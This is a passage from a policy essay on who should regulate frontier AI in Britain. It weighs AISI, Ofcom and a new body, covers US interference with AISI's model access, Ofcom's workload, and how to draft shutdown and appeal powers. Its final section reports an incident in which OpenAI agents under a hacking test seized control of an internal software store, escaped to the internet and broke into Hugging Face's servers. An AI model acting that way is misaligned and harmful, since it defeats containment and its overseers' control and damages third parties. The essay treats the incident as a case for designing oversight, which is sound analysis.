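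Many of AISI's admirers don't want it to become the enforcer, mainly because they worry that companies would be less candid with it. A company that trusts AISI may hand over an unfinished model, remove the safeguards and lend an engineer to explain a strange result. A legal demand can produce the model and the documents, but it is much harder to compel an engineer to mention something nobody thought to ask about. The Tony Blair Institute compares AISI to the National Physical Laboratory, which is respected for its measurements and has no regulatory role. The Institute would let AISI monitor whether companies keep their safety commitments and report on them publicly, while another body imposed the penalties.

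People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to that paper, though they didn't necessarily endorse every point. AI companies have an interest in a tester that can't fine them, but they may still be right that companies would be more candid with one. Britain separates investigation from regulation in aviation for the same reason. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines.

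Keeping AISI separate from the regulator wouldn't protect candour by itself. If AISI passes everything it learns to the regulator, developers will be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator. The National Cyber Security Centre handles a similar problem through a 2023 agreement, under which it doesn't pass on what a hacked organisation tells it in confidence to the data protection regulator without seeking that organisation's consent. AISI could promise something similar for its voluntary research, while freely sharing results from tests the regulator had ordered. There would have to be an exception for serious danger, such as a model that was about to help someone make a virus. Developers would then worry about how wide the exception was, and some would say less. I don't think any drafting removes this problem completely.

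The reply is that companies can ignore advice from a body with no power. AISI's own results partly support this. Transformer reported that AISI found safeguards vary widely between companies, usually depending on how much effort and money each has put into them. AISI can show a careless developer where its safeguards fail, but it can't make the developer spend money on them. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe, and called for statutory powers and closer work with sector regulators.

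ControlAI has gone further and proposed making AISI itself the regulator, with the power to license frontier developers. Even the Tony Blair Institute once saw some merit in combining research with regulation. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes an earlier plan for a national laboratory that would become the "brain" of a UK regulator, because controlling AI would remain a research problem. Combining the two roles would let the scientists who best understand a model help decide what to do about it, but they would lose much of the informal help that lets them understand it.

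Separating the jobs seems better while developers mostly cooperate, provided the regulator can order a test when cooperation stops. Cooperation stopped for a while in the autumn of 2026, and the developers weren't the only ones responsible.

### How Washington interrupted AISI's access

In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively banning foreign users. Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 abroad in July, but in Britain it reached only a few banks, mainly the UK arms of American lenders, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). That month Onwurah warned that Britain risked having its access to critical technology cut off "at the whim of its partners" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign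 AI capabilities*).

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In February, Narayan had seen no reason to redesign the institute to improve its access to models.

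On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an American official said the White House wanted US systems secured before the companies shared the models with partners (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

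It is less clear whether the request explains the missing model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, while Mint says only that the company appears to have followed it. Anthropic itself said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, even though the American official described the review as the policy for every new frontier model. US testers may have finished with Astra but not with Mythos 5.1, though this is a guess.

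The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC attributes this to lobbying by Narayan. The next day he announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine).

### Would a legal demand have worked?

Suppose a British regulator had already held the power to demand unreleased models and had sent Anthropic a notice for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

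If the only obstacle was an informal request from the White House, the notice might well have helped. Anthropic could have told American officials that British law required it to comply and no US law required it to refuse. A company that wanted to cooperate with AISI would probably have welcomed the excuse. The regulator could also have fined Anthropic for refusing.

A formal American ban would be much harder to overcome. The June restrictions showed that the US government could impose one, and breaking US export rules can be a crime. English courts can order a company to hand over material even when foreign law forbids it, but they consider how likely the company is to be prosecuted abroad. An American developer choosing between a British fine and an American prosecution would almost certainly pay the fine. It might also be unable to comply if the model was stored on US servers and only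 engineers there could release it.

The law would also need to cover models that weren't on sale in Britain. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty triggered by a British release wouldn't have applied, and the regulator would have had no planned British launch to block. It could have threatened to restrict Anthropic's other products, but doing so would have hurt British businesses that relied on Claude, while British banks were asking for more access to Anthropic's models.

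AISI's directors wrote in November that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, according to Inc. Russia's summary of their letter. A regulator can't demand access to a model it doesn't know exists, so a power to demand access would need a duty on developers to disclose what they have built.

Google DeepMind is the most promising exception, because British courts have direct jurisdiction over its London staff. The American government could still restrict what Google sent to London, and Google might respond to aggressive British demands by moving its most sensitive work to California.

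Narayan wrote in April that companies operating in the UK are subject to its laws and to independent regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK’s tech sovereignty approach*. That is correct, but it gives Britain little leverage over a model in another country. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 that the UK needed to be realistic about its negotiating power. It also pointed out that if Britain demanded deep access, other governments might ask for the same, and each extra copy or connection would create another opportunity for theft. It suggested that countries could recognise each other's safety tests. This would save work when both sides tested for the same dangers, but in September the US's stated priority was the security of American systems. Britain would also often be accepting results from a US testing body that has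 much less money than AISI.

Diplomacy restored access within about three weeks of the Politico report. A contested legal notice would probably have taken longer, and an appeal could have lasted months. But that access depends on the White House not changing its mind again, whereas a statutory power would still apply the next time a company refused for its own reasons.

Ofcom, the Information Commission and a new body would all face the same American law, so none of this favours one over the others. Their independence could complicate the negotiations. Narayan could lobby Washington on AISI's behalf because it is part of the government, but he couldn't have promised that an independent regulator would withdraw its notice in return for a deal. The regulator and ministers would therefore need to agree in advance who speaks to the Americans when a demand for a model becomes a dispute between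 governments.

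## Mandate creep and competing duties

Even if AISI does the testing, someone at the regulator has to read the results and decide what to do. At a host regulator, the board would also have to deal with phone companies, television channels or privacy complaints.

Mandate creep is the gradual widening of a regulator's work beyond the purpose for which Parliament gave it a power. People who raise this objection to Ofcom often conflate three worries. Ofcom might neglect frontier AI because its other duties attract more attention. It might use its frontier AI powers to pursue its older concerns, for example by using a right to test models for biological weapons to find out whether they produce pornography. Or ministers might keep giving it new tasks because it already exists and has staff.

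Guarding against mandate creep can make neglect more likely. If Parliament words the frontier powers very narrowly, Ofcom will find them hard to stretch, but its managers will have little use for them in their daily work and may forget about them.

### How Ofcom's remit grew

Ofcom took over from five regulators, including Oftel and the Radio Authority, in 2003. Parliament and ministers have added to its work ever since.

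| Year | New work | Who did it before |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Telecoms, television, radio and radio spectrum | Five separate regulators |
| 2011 | Post | Postcomm |
| 2017 | The BBC's standards and performance | Mainly the BBC Trust |
| 2022 | Stronger rules on the security of telecoms networks | Ofcom, with weaker powers |
| 2023 | Online safety | Nobody, apart from Ofcom's narrower rules for video-sharing services |
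| 2025 | Premium-rate phone services | Phone-paid Services Authority |

Its principal duty is to further the interests of citizens in communications matters and of consumers in the relevant markets. Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) lists the main duties that go with it. Ofcom must make sure that:

- the UK has a wide range of communications services
- companies and public bodies make the best use of the radio spectrum
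- television and radio offer a variety of high-quality programmes
- broadcasters don't harm, offend or treat people unfairly, or invade their privacy
- the BBC answers for its content, its performance and its effect on competitors
- online services have systems that protect people from harmful content
- the whole country has a postal service
- digital infrastructure is secure and resilient.

It must also have regard to economic growth, and it enforces competition law in communications alongside the CMA.

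Ofcom's *Annual reports and plans* describes the Online Safety Act as "the biggest expansion in Ofcom's powers in twenty years". Sir Ian Cheshire, who became chair in June 2026, told MPs that the Act had turned Ofcom into a "very different animal" with 450 more people (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

Ofcom took over post, the BBC and premium-rate services from other bodies, along with rules and case files its staff could use from the first day. Online safety mostly didn't come this way, and frontier AI wouldn't either. Ofcom's good record with the inherited jobs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it could oversee frontier AI well.

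### The workload in late 2026

In June 2026 Keir Starmer's government announced a ban on social media for under-16s. On the same day Dawes (2026), Ofcom's chief executive, told the technology secretary that her staff had already started work on it. She promised an assessment of age checks by the end of October and a report on the ban's effects within a year of its start. The technology secretary had acknowledged the "additional burden" and promised money, but officials still had to work out the details.

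Ofcom published the assessment on time. The assessment identified four methods that can reliably show whether someone is 16, including photo ID matching and facial age estimation, according to Cybernews' *UK social media ban could expand online age checks*. Ofcom also studied the role of app stores, which the Online Safety Act doesn't regulate. The government plans to publish the first regulations for the ban before the end of 2026, and Ofcom will then consult on guidance for platforms, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods*. The ban will probably start in spring 2027, and Ofcom will have to enforce it.

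On 16 November Ofcom also tightened its rules on child sexual abuse material. Cyprus Mail reported that, if Parliament approves the changes, services will have to ban users who share such material and do more to detect known images, starting in early 2027. Some will have to use automated tools to find previously unidentified images. Ofcom plans to consult next year on directing certain services to use specific technologies.

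All this comes before Ofcom has fully implemented the original Act, which Booth (2026), in *The role and effectiveness of Ofcom*, expects it to do by mid-2027. Ofcom's other duties also continue. In the last week of November, it fined four pornography sites, revoked a television channel's licence, opened two consultations on online safety and warned the public about Christmas scams, according to the news list beside its *Further findings from our latest look at the nation’s connectivity*. That month it also asked the BBC to explain how £500 million of savings would affect audiences.

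If Ofcom does any of these jobs badly, someone affected will complain. Viewers and listeners sent it tens of thousands of complaints about programmes last year. Hardly anyone outside the industry would know that a developer had started a dangerous training run, so nobody would complain about it.

### Has Ofcom neglected anything?

The clearest case of a new task from ministers displacing Ofcom's older work comes from the child protection package. Ofcom had consulted on rules for children's livestreaming, but decided not to proceed with some of them because many sites will soon have to keep under-16s off. According to the Society for Computers & Law, critics replied that Ofcom should use every tool it has. Ofcom's reasoning is sensible for younger children, but the ban won't cover 16- and 17-year-olds, who also livestream.

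Ofcom has also missed its target of assessing every broadcasting complaint within 15 working days. On 11 December 2025 it received a complaint about a GB News interview with President Trump, but it didn't open an investigation until 24 April 2026. Ofcom said it had at first thought the complaint was about a different programme. In *Work of Ofcom evidence session* (2026), a letter, the chair of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee asks why the mistake took so long to correct. Nobody has shown that online safety work caused the delay, and one mishandled complaint out of thousands is weak evidence about the whole organisation.

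Ofcom's competition powers are a closer comparison with frontier AI, because they are serious but its staff rarely need them for routine work. Mondaq's *Ofcom Update Competition Enforcement Guidance* notes that Ofcom has brought relatively few competition cases, though it now seems to want to bring more. Bringing so few may have been good judgement, since Ofcom can often fix a telecoms problem faster with its ordinary telecoms rules. It would have no substitute for a power to stop a dangerous model, so leaving that power unused would matter more.

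However, Ofcom has kept up most of its older work. In the year to March 2026 it finished updating its rules under the Media Act 2024 and set the rules for broadband networks until 2031. It expects its takeover of the Phone-paid Services Authority to save £6.7 million over five years. It fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for failing to protect customers with emergency alarms, and Royal Mail £21 million for late letters. Each fine was about three times the total of its online safety fines by October 2026. Luna-Esteban (2026), in *How our consumer supervision work protects telecoms customers*, says Ofcom has recently increased its supervision of phone and broadband companies. As an Ofcom director, she can be expected to present this favourably, but she gives specific examples, such as making ten companies improve how they handle complaints.

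Fines show that Ofcom is paying attention, but not that it gets results. The Royal Mail fine was the company's third in under two years, and it had delivered only 77% of first-class letters on time. Similarly, Ofcom reported in October "no significant change" in the proportion of children who came across harmful content in the first nine months of the new online safety duties. A Lords committee is already investigating whether the Online Safety Act works, and Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms* reports that campaigners are demanding faster enforcement.

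Ofcom can evidently take on new duties without dropping old ones when it gets money and staff. The danger for frontier AI is that online safety, Ofcom's most urgent duty, is still going badly in public and could draw staff away. If a minister is demanding progress on children's safety while thirty good frontier AI engineers have no emergency that month, a manager will be tempted to borrow some of them. Cheshire told the MPs that Ofcom was about the right size but would need more resources for online safety, particularly for the ban, and he wasn't allowing for frontier AI.

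### Would Ofcom stretch frontier powers?

So far, critics have more often accused Ofcom of reading its powers too narrowly than too broadly. Graham Smith's internet law blog post *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) lists that complaint alongside opposite ones, that the Act's scope is unclear and that it makes companies remove too much. In the Grok case, Ofcom said openly what it couldn't investigate. Cheshire wants Ofcom to be bolder, but he suggested asking the government for more powers when it reaches the limits of the Act. New powers would add to Ofcom's work, but ministers and Parliament would decide whether to grant them.

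The October judgment on information notices shows how broadly Ofcom could use its powers if its attitude changed. Ofcom had asked Meta, X and TikTok for data including how many users had seen harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The companies argued that Ofcom was using its general power to get information that Parliament had meant it to collect through annual transparency reports. The court disagreed, holding that the two powers serve different purposes, as Legal 500 explains. Ofcom did nothing wrong here, but if a frontier AI Act let it demand any information it needed to "reduce the risks of AI", a court would be unlikely to stop it from asking about almost any AI product.

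A more likely form of stretching is that Ofcom's staff would see frontier AI as another kind of content. Ofcom's priorities for 2026–27 are children, terrorism and illegal hate, and the safety of women and girls, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap*. In November Ofcom published research that found children and adults turning to chatbots for companionship. Someone who has spent years on these subjects will ask what a model says to a user. With frontier models, it may be more important to ask what the model can do when no user is there, such as breaking into another company's computers. A host could use its powers lawfully and still spend most of its effort on the wrong question.

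### Ministers and the regulator that is already there

The worry with the strongest evidence is that ministers will keep adding tasks. They added fraudulent advertising to the Online Safety Bill shortly before introducing it to Parliament. They have since taken a power to bring more chatbots under the Act, and they want Ofcom to oversee data centres. Yan reports that they also sought a power in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to rewrite the law on children's internet access by regulation. Professor Woods told her that the two sets of changes amounted to about a third of the Online Safety Act. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK compared the Act to Frankenstein, with pieces "bolted on" over time.

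The under-16 ban may be expanding before it takes effect. A minister said it would cover platforms that exist for online interaction, let users post material and use an algorithm. According to Graham Smith, the culture secretary then suggested that it might extend to online marketplaces with messaging. If she goes ahead, Ofcom will have to work out how these marketplaces, including second-hand furniture sites, should check their customers' ages.

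Ofcom can't refuse a duty that Parliament gives it. It could ask for more time or money, but Dawes accepted the first tasks for the ban before Parliament had seen any regulations. Cheshire also told the MPs that he would probably talk to the Secretary of State about Ofcom's review of its online safety work, so that the two "vaguely" lined up, before discussing the details with the committee. This is normal for a public body and doesn't mean that ministers decide cases, but it shows how a regulator can make each decision independently and still let ministers shape most of its timetable.

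Ministers can reasonably give Ofcom a new problem that resembles its existing work, since this is usually cheaper than setting up another regulator. But each addition can make sense by itself while nobody asks what Ofcom will do less of.

### A new AI body could creep too

A new body would start without Ofcom's duties over post, broadband and the BBC, but it would also be the only UK regulator with "AI" in its name. Suppose that in its second year, a recruitment program is found to have rejected thousands of women. The program is far less advanced than a frontier model, but newspapers would ask why the AI regulator hadn't stopped it, and a minister could respond by widening its remit. After further scandals over AI in schools, benefits and self-driving taxis, the body might be covering every use of AI with a staff that Parliament had meant to oversee ten developers.

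A wider remit already has political support, because the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one regulator for the whole economy. The new body's leaders might also welcome it, since it would bring a larger budget and a reason to exist in years when frontier models cause no problems.

AISI is a small example of a mandate that both narrowed and widened. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also announced a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects included child sexual abuse images. That problem is serious, but it is quite different from loss of control, and Ofcom was already working on it.

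A new body would therefore be better protected against neglect than against mandate creep. It couldn't move its engineers to work on a social media ban unless ministers gave it that job, but its remit could still grow so that, within a few years, only one of its many teams worked on catastrophic risk.

### The free speech dispute with America

Ofcom would bring its existing disputes into AI oversight. Some of the sites it regulates for online safety are American, and their owners say they are exercising their constitutional right to free speech. The message board 4chan and the forum Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, after it accused them of ignoring its requests for information.

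A US judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because his court had no jurisdiction. He said the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*. He added that Ofcom would most likely need American courts to enforce a judgment, and that the forums could defend themselves there.

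Ofcom said the court had acknowledged its right to investigate. Preston Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, took the judge's remarks as a warning that Ofcom's fines would fail in America. He is 4chan's lawyer, and the remarks weren't a ruling on that point, so he probably makes too much of them. But Dawes told MPs in October that Ofcom might have to accept that it couldn't recover some fines if foreign courts obstructed it.

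American politicians have also criticised the Act, including Vice President JD Vance, who objected to its age checks. When Ofcom published a report in October on how X handles illegal hate and terrorist content, the Republican congressman Mike Rulli posted that Britain was enforcing "British censorship on U.S. soil" (quoted in The Poke, *A Maga furiously accused Brits of trying to sidestep America's First Amendment*, 2026). Rulli backs the GRANITE Act, a bill now before both houses of Congress. According to Preston Byrne, it would remove the legal immunity of foreign "censors" and let Americans sue them in federal court (quoted in Tsai, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, 2026).

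If Ofcom oversaw frontier AI, it would be asking Meta and Elon Musk's companies to cooperate on AI while fighting them in court over social media. Cheshire said that Meta was suing Ofcom three times, though it was still engaging with the regulator, and that Ofcom had two lawyers in court that week against the companies' 50. Ofcom has told the Lords that it works in a "highly litigious environment", according to Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act*, and it also faces several appeals over which services belong in its special categories. Its lawyers could be busy with these cases when a frontier AI case arrived.

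The political effect might be worse. If Ofcom demanded an unreleased American model to test whether it could help someone make a virus, a congressman could say that the British censor wanted to control what American AI says. The accusation would be unfair, but it would be easy to believe if Ofcom had fined an American website the same week. And if the GRANITE Act became law, Ofcom might be sued in the United States over any frontier AI order that changed a model's answers. An order about how securely a company stores its models would look much less like censorship.

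A new body would avoid some of these problems. It would have no past disputes with 4chan or X, and it could truthfully tell American officials that it had no power over lawful speech. They worry about biological weapons and hacking too, so the two governments would have shared concerns to discuss besides the First Amendment.

A new body wouldn't escape all American opposition, though. A British order to an American company would still be a foreign order, whichever regulator issued it. AISI isn't involved in the dispute over speech, but in September the White House still asked companies to withhold new models from it. A new body would also lose its main advantage if its remit grew to include what chatbots say about politics or race. Staying out of speech regulation is probably one of the better arguments for a separate body, since the regulator would mainly need access to American models,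 but it depends on ministers keeping the remit narrow.

### The case for breadth

Supporters of Ofcom can reply that a broad regulator sees connections that a narrow one would miss. In its November report on the nation's networks, Ofcom noted that developments in AI had increased the threats to them, and that it was working with phone companies and the National Cyber Security Centre in response. If a new model became very good at finding flaws in network equipment, Ofcom could question the developer and warn the phone companies the same day. A frontier body would first have to build those contacts, whereas Ofcom already talks to these companies every week.

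Breadth may also protect a regulator from capture, which means coming to serve the companies it regulates. A small frontier AI body would deal almost entirely with ten developers. Ofcom would also oversee broadcasters, phone companies and Royal Mail, some of which would complain if an AI company got special treatment. Large regulators also draw their leaders from industry. Cheshire has sat on the boards of BT and Channel 4, both of which Ofcom regulates, but that gives him no obvious reason to be lenient with OpenAI.

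A broad regulator is harder to capture only if it doesn't neglect frontier AI. Its breadth protects the board from capture more than it protects the frontier team, and if the board rarely discussed frontier AI, the team would make most of the decisions without much scrutiny.

### What an auditor could watch

Each of these problems would leave traces well before a disaster, although every trace could have an innocent explanation.

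| Problem | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The host neglects frontier AI | It lends frontier staff to other teams, or takes longer to act on AISI's test results | Skilled people are hard to hire, and newer models are harder to judge |
| The host stretches its frontier powers | Its frontier notices ask about matters such as pornography or misinformation | One fault in a model is causing both kinds of harm |
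| Ministers keep adding tasks | New duties arrive before the money for them, and planned work disappears | The new duty makes the old work unnecessary |

An auditor could test whether the mandate was being stretched by picking twenty frontier notices at random and asking staff which frontier danger each one addressed. If staff couldn't answer for five of them, the problem would be hard to dismiss. To check the effect of added tasks, a committee could compare the work plan Ofcom already publishes every March with its annual report each summer, and ask what happened to anything missing. The same checks would work for a new body, where the most useful figure might be the share of staff time spent on models that aren't at the frontier.

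Neglect is harder to check because Ofcom would have to publish figures it doesn't need for anything else. Beyond the Vote's *Pre-appointment hearing for the Chair of Ofcom* (2026) reports that MPs asked in May for clear measures of Ofcom's performance within six months of Cheshire's appointment. He has promised to develop some. The measures he described to MPs in October were about what people, especially children, experience online. They wouldn't show a committee whether a frontier AI engineer had spent the past six months checking age verification software.

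It also isn't clear which Commons committee would ask how many Ofcom staff work on frontier AI. The chairs of the science, business and culture committees all attended Cheshire's hearing in May. Each committee has a good reason to question Ofcom, but could assume that one of the others was checking the staff numbers.

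## Writing the assignment into law

A bill could make Ofcom the frontier AI regulator in one sentence, or create a new body in a few. Either way, someone would still have to decide the regulator's purpose, who pays for it, who can halt a model and how a company can object. If the Act doesn't settle these points, the regulator's managers and its sponsor department will do so later, possibly in a hurry after an accident.

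### Naming the regulator

Parliament can name the regulator in the Act or let ministers designate one afterwards. Leaving the choice to ministers makes a bill easier to pass, because MPs who want Ofcom and MPs who want a new body can both vote for it. But no regulator will hire many people for a job it may not get, and a minister who dislikes a decision can threaten to give the job to another body.

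The Digital Economy Act 2017 let ministers choose the regulator for age checks on pornography and the date the checks would start. They designated the British Board of Film Classification in February 2018, and it wrote its guidance. In October 2019 ministers abandoned the scheme before any duty took effect. They could do so without asking Parliament to repeal any of the Act, although the choice of regulator wasn't the main problem. Ofcom began enforcing similar age checks in 2025.

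An Act can also name a body and leave nearly everything else about it open. Lord Clement-Jones's clause, among the amendments the UK Parliament published in July 2026, named an Office for Cyber Resilience as the single cyber regulator and listed its functions. It left the Office's constitution, membership, staffing, funding and accountability to regulations, and let ministers amend any other Act to set it up.

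For frontier AI, the Act should probably name the regulator, set the latest date on which its duties begin, and let ministers move the job to another body only with the approval of both Houses. In 2023 Parliament gave ministers a similar power over building safety, which let them replace the Health and Safety Executive without a new Act. But a regulator that knows it may lose the job has less reason to invest in it.

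### Objective, money and staff

Without a separate objective, Ofcom would have to fit frontier AI into its principal duty to citizens and consumers in communications. The Act could instead require it to reduce the risk of mass casualties, major cyber attacks and loss of human control from the most capable models. Staff could then justify spending time on a model with no users. A company could also challenge a notice unrelated to those dangers, which would limit how far Ofcom could stretch its remit.

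A list like this may leave out a danger that nobody has thought of, while a phrase such as "harm from AI" would cover almost everything. A short list that ministers can extend with Parliament's approval is a reasonable compromise. The Act also has to specify what happens when objectives conflict. A company facing a pause would cite Ofcom's duty to have regard to economic growth. Parliament could let Ofcom consider growth when it sets routine requirements, but not when it makes a decision about an imminent catastrophe.

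Standard wording can also cause problems. Clement-Jones's clause would have required his Office to act only in "cases in which action is needed", a phrase Parliament has used for regulators before. The phrase suits inspections of water companies, but a frontier regulator may have to stop a test before it knows whether action is needed, and the company's lawyers would quote the phrase in court.

Money is easier to ring-fence. Parliament can create a levy like Ofcom's for online safety and require separate accounts. The host regulator could still overcharge the frontier unit for its share of building, legal and payroll costs, so an auditor should check those charges.

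Keeping the host regulator from moving the unit's staff to other work is harder. A minimum headcount in the Act would soon be out of date, and a host could meet it by giving other employees new job titles. A better rule would give the unit a director who serves a fixed term, controls its budget and must agree before the host lends its engineers to another team. The Act should also let the unit borrow staff, since it might need fifty of Ofcom's lawyers and investigators for a fortnight after a serious incident.

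### Who may order a halt

Alex Sobel's shutdown clause gave the decision to the Secretary of State, who answers to Parliament, can hear secret intelligence and can call the US government. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* required the minister to try to arrange a debate in each House after reporting to Parliament. It also provided for a check, before operators restarted, of what had gone wrong and what they had done to prevent a repeat.

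Ministers may spare a company whose investment they want, or halt one for political reasons. Mondaq (2026) reported that in this case they rejected the power altogether.

A regulator's board would be more independent, but a dozen part-time members are hard to assemble at short notice. The Act could let one named official impose a halt for 72 hours and require a small committee to confirm it or let it lapse. Ministers could keep a separate power for national emergencies. If the Act gives the regulator and ministers the same power without specifying who should act first, each may wait for the other.

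California is considering a narrower power. Experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also want developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. That requirement would be worth copying in any design, because an order is useless if the company's engineers don't know how to carry it out.

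### AISI's advice

Most of the government's expertise is at AISI, so the Act should make the regulator consult it. But AISI has no legal existence of its own, so ministers could abolish it and leave the regulator without the body it is required to consult. Parliament could put AISI into statute, or require the Secretary of State to maintain a body that can test frontier models and answer the regulator's requests by a deadline.

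The duty to consult AISI must not require its consent, because ministers run the institute and could use it to veto the regulator's decisions. The regulator should be free to disagree and publish its reasons, leaving out anything secret. In an emergency, it should be able to act first and consult within a day. Otherwise, a company could get an urgent order overturned because the regulator had not consulted AISI beforehand.

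Consulting the companies and the public raises the same problem. Another of Clement-Jones's amendments would have set a minimum of eight weeks for consultation on codes and general rules, unless ministers published reasons why a shorter period was urgently needed. Eight weeks suits a frontier AI code quite well but would make no sense for an order about one model.

### Appeals

A tribunal hearing an appeal against a regulator can review only whether the regulator acted lawfully and rationally, or it can decide the whole question again. For Ofcom's online safety decisions, the Upper Tribunal applies the narrower test, which is quicker and respects the regulator's expertise. Under that test, a company could lose even if most experts thought the regulator had made a mistake. A full rehearing would protect the company better, but it would become a long dispute between scientific witnesses, and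 the company could afford to hire more of them than the regulator could.

The tribunal could sensibly apply the narrower test to short interim orders and hold a full rehearing for large fines or a ban lasting months. The order should stay in force until the tribunal rules, because otherwise the company could release the model before then.

Sobel's amendment would also have let the High Court order compensation. This is fair to a company that loses millions because of an official's mistake, and might make companies less hostile to the power. But a regulator that had to pay compensation from a budget of £40 million would hesitate to halt a product worth far more. If Parliament wants compensation, the Treasury should pay it.

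### Review and expiry

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill requires ministers to report on how the law is working at least every five years. Clement-Jones proposed every three, which is still a long time in AI. He also wanted companies to be able to show compliance by meeting recognised security standards, reviewed every three years. That interval could work for locks and passwords, but a three-year-old test for dangerous capabilities would be close to useless.

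An expiry date is a stronger measure because ministers can't ignore it as easily as a critical review. But good staff start leaving a year before the date, companies delay difficult cases in the hope that the power will disappear, and a busy Parliament may renew the law without reading it. Parliament could avoid much of this by keeping the powers permanent and putting the expiry date on the choice of host. After four years, both Houses would have to confirm the host or approve a move, and the host would carry on until they did.

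### Between a new body and a plain extension

Parliament can also create something inside or beside an existing regulator. Britain has tried three versions of this.

The smallest change is to create a statutory committee inside the host regulator. The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to have a Content Board, which deals with matters such as television and radio standards and includes members for each nation of the UK. Ofcom appoints the members and decides which functions to give the board. The Content Board has lasted more than twenty years, so a committee can survive in a regulator that keeps taking on other work. But it has mostly been an adviser, and Ofcom's main board can take a different view.

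A frontier committee would need the power to decide, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee is a better model for that. It has had the legal power to set interest rates since 1998, and the Bank's other managers can't overrule it. Under the same arrangement, Ofcom's chair would have to defend decisions that Ofcom's board hadn't made. The Bank reduces this problem by having its governor chair the Monetary Policy Committee. Ofcom's chair could also chair the frontier committee, though this would take up some of the chair's time.

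Parliament went further with the Payment Systems Regulator, requiring the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to set it up as a separate company under an Act of 2013. It became fully operational in April 2015, with its own board, objectives and fees, but used the FCA's building and support staff. In October 2024 it made banks start reimbursing most victims of a common kind of payment fraud. Five months later Keir Starmer's government announced that it would abolish the regulator and move most of its work into the FCA. Ministers said payment companies had complained about dealing with three regulators.

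Those companies already dealt with the FCA, so a second regulator in the same building looked like duplication. Frontier developers could make the same complaint about dealing with both Ofcom and its subsidiary, especially over chatbots. The arrangement lasted about ten years before ministers decided to end it, which might be long enough for frontier AI. But the second regulator's separate legal status didn't protect it from a government that wanted fewer regulators.

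The last version is a unit that starts inside a host body and moves out later. The Building Safety Regulator left the Health and Safety Executive in January 2026 with a backlog still to clear. The Trade Remedies Authority, which investigates unfairly cheap imports, had a more orderly start. Its staff began as a directorate in the trade department because the bill to create the Authority was late. The Trade Act, passed in April 2021, included powers to transfer staff, property and contracts from the department to the Authority, which opened that June.

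The Authority's independence had limits. It recommended ending import protection for several kinds of steel, and by the end of that month ministers had changed the law so they could extend some of that protection. Moving a unit out of a department therefore doesn't stop ministers from overruling it, though in this case they had to do so in public, which is some safeguard.

Frontier AI oversight could start quickly in a unit at Ofcom, with a planned move to a dedicated body later. But the move might never happen if the unit seems to be managing, or might happen during a crisis if the unit is struggling. A drafter could reduce both risks by writing the transfer scheme at the start. The scheme would list which staff, contracts, computers and open investigations would move. It would also keep existing notices and orders valid after the move, since companies under investigation could otherwise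 argue that these had lapsed.

### The Hugging Face attack under four designs

The attack of July 2026 is a useful test case because OpenAI published a detailed timeline. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment the company believed was isolated. The agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory, and they used it to post messages to each other and to reach the internet.

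| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board. On-call staff advise that the test can continue. |
| Sunday 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, and shut it down. |
| Tuesday 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt system. |
| Wednesday 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
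| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who did it. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. It tells Hugging Face and starts shutting down the tests. |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| Saturday 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved, a research prototype. |

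About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

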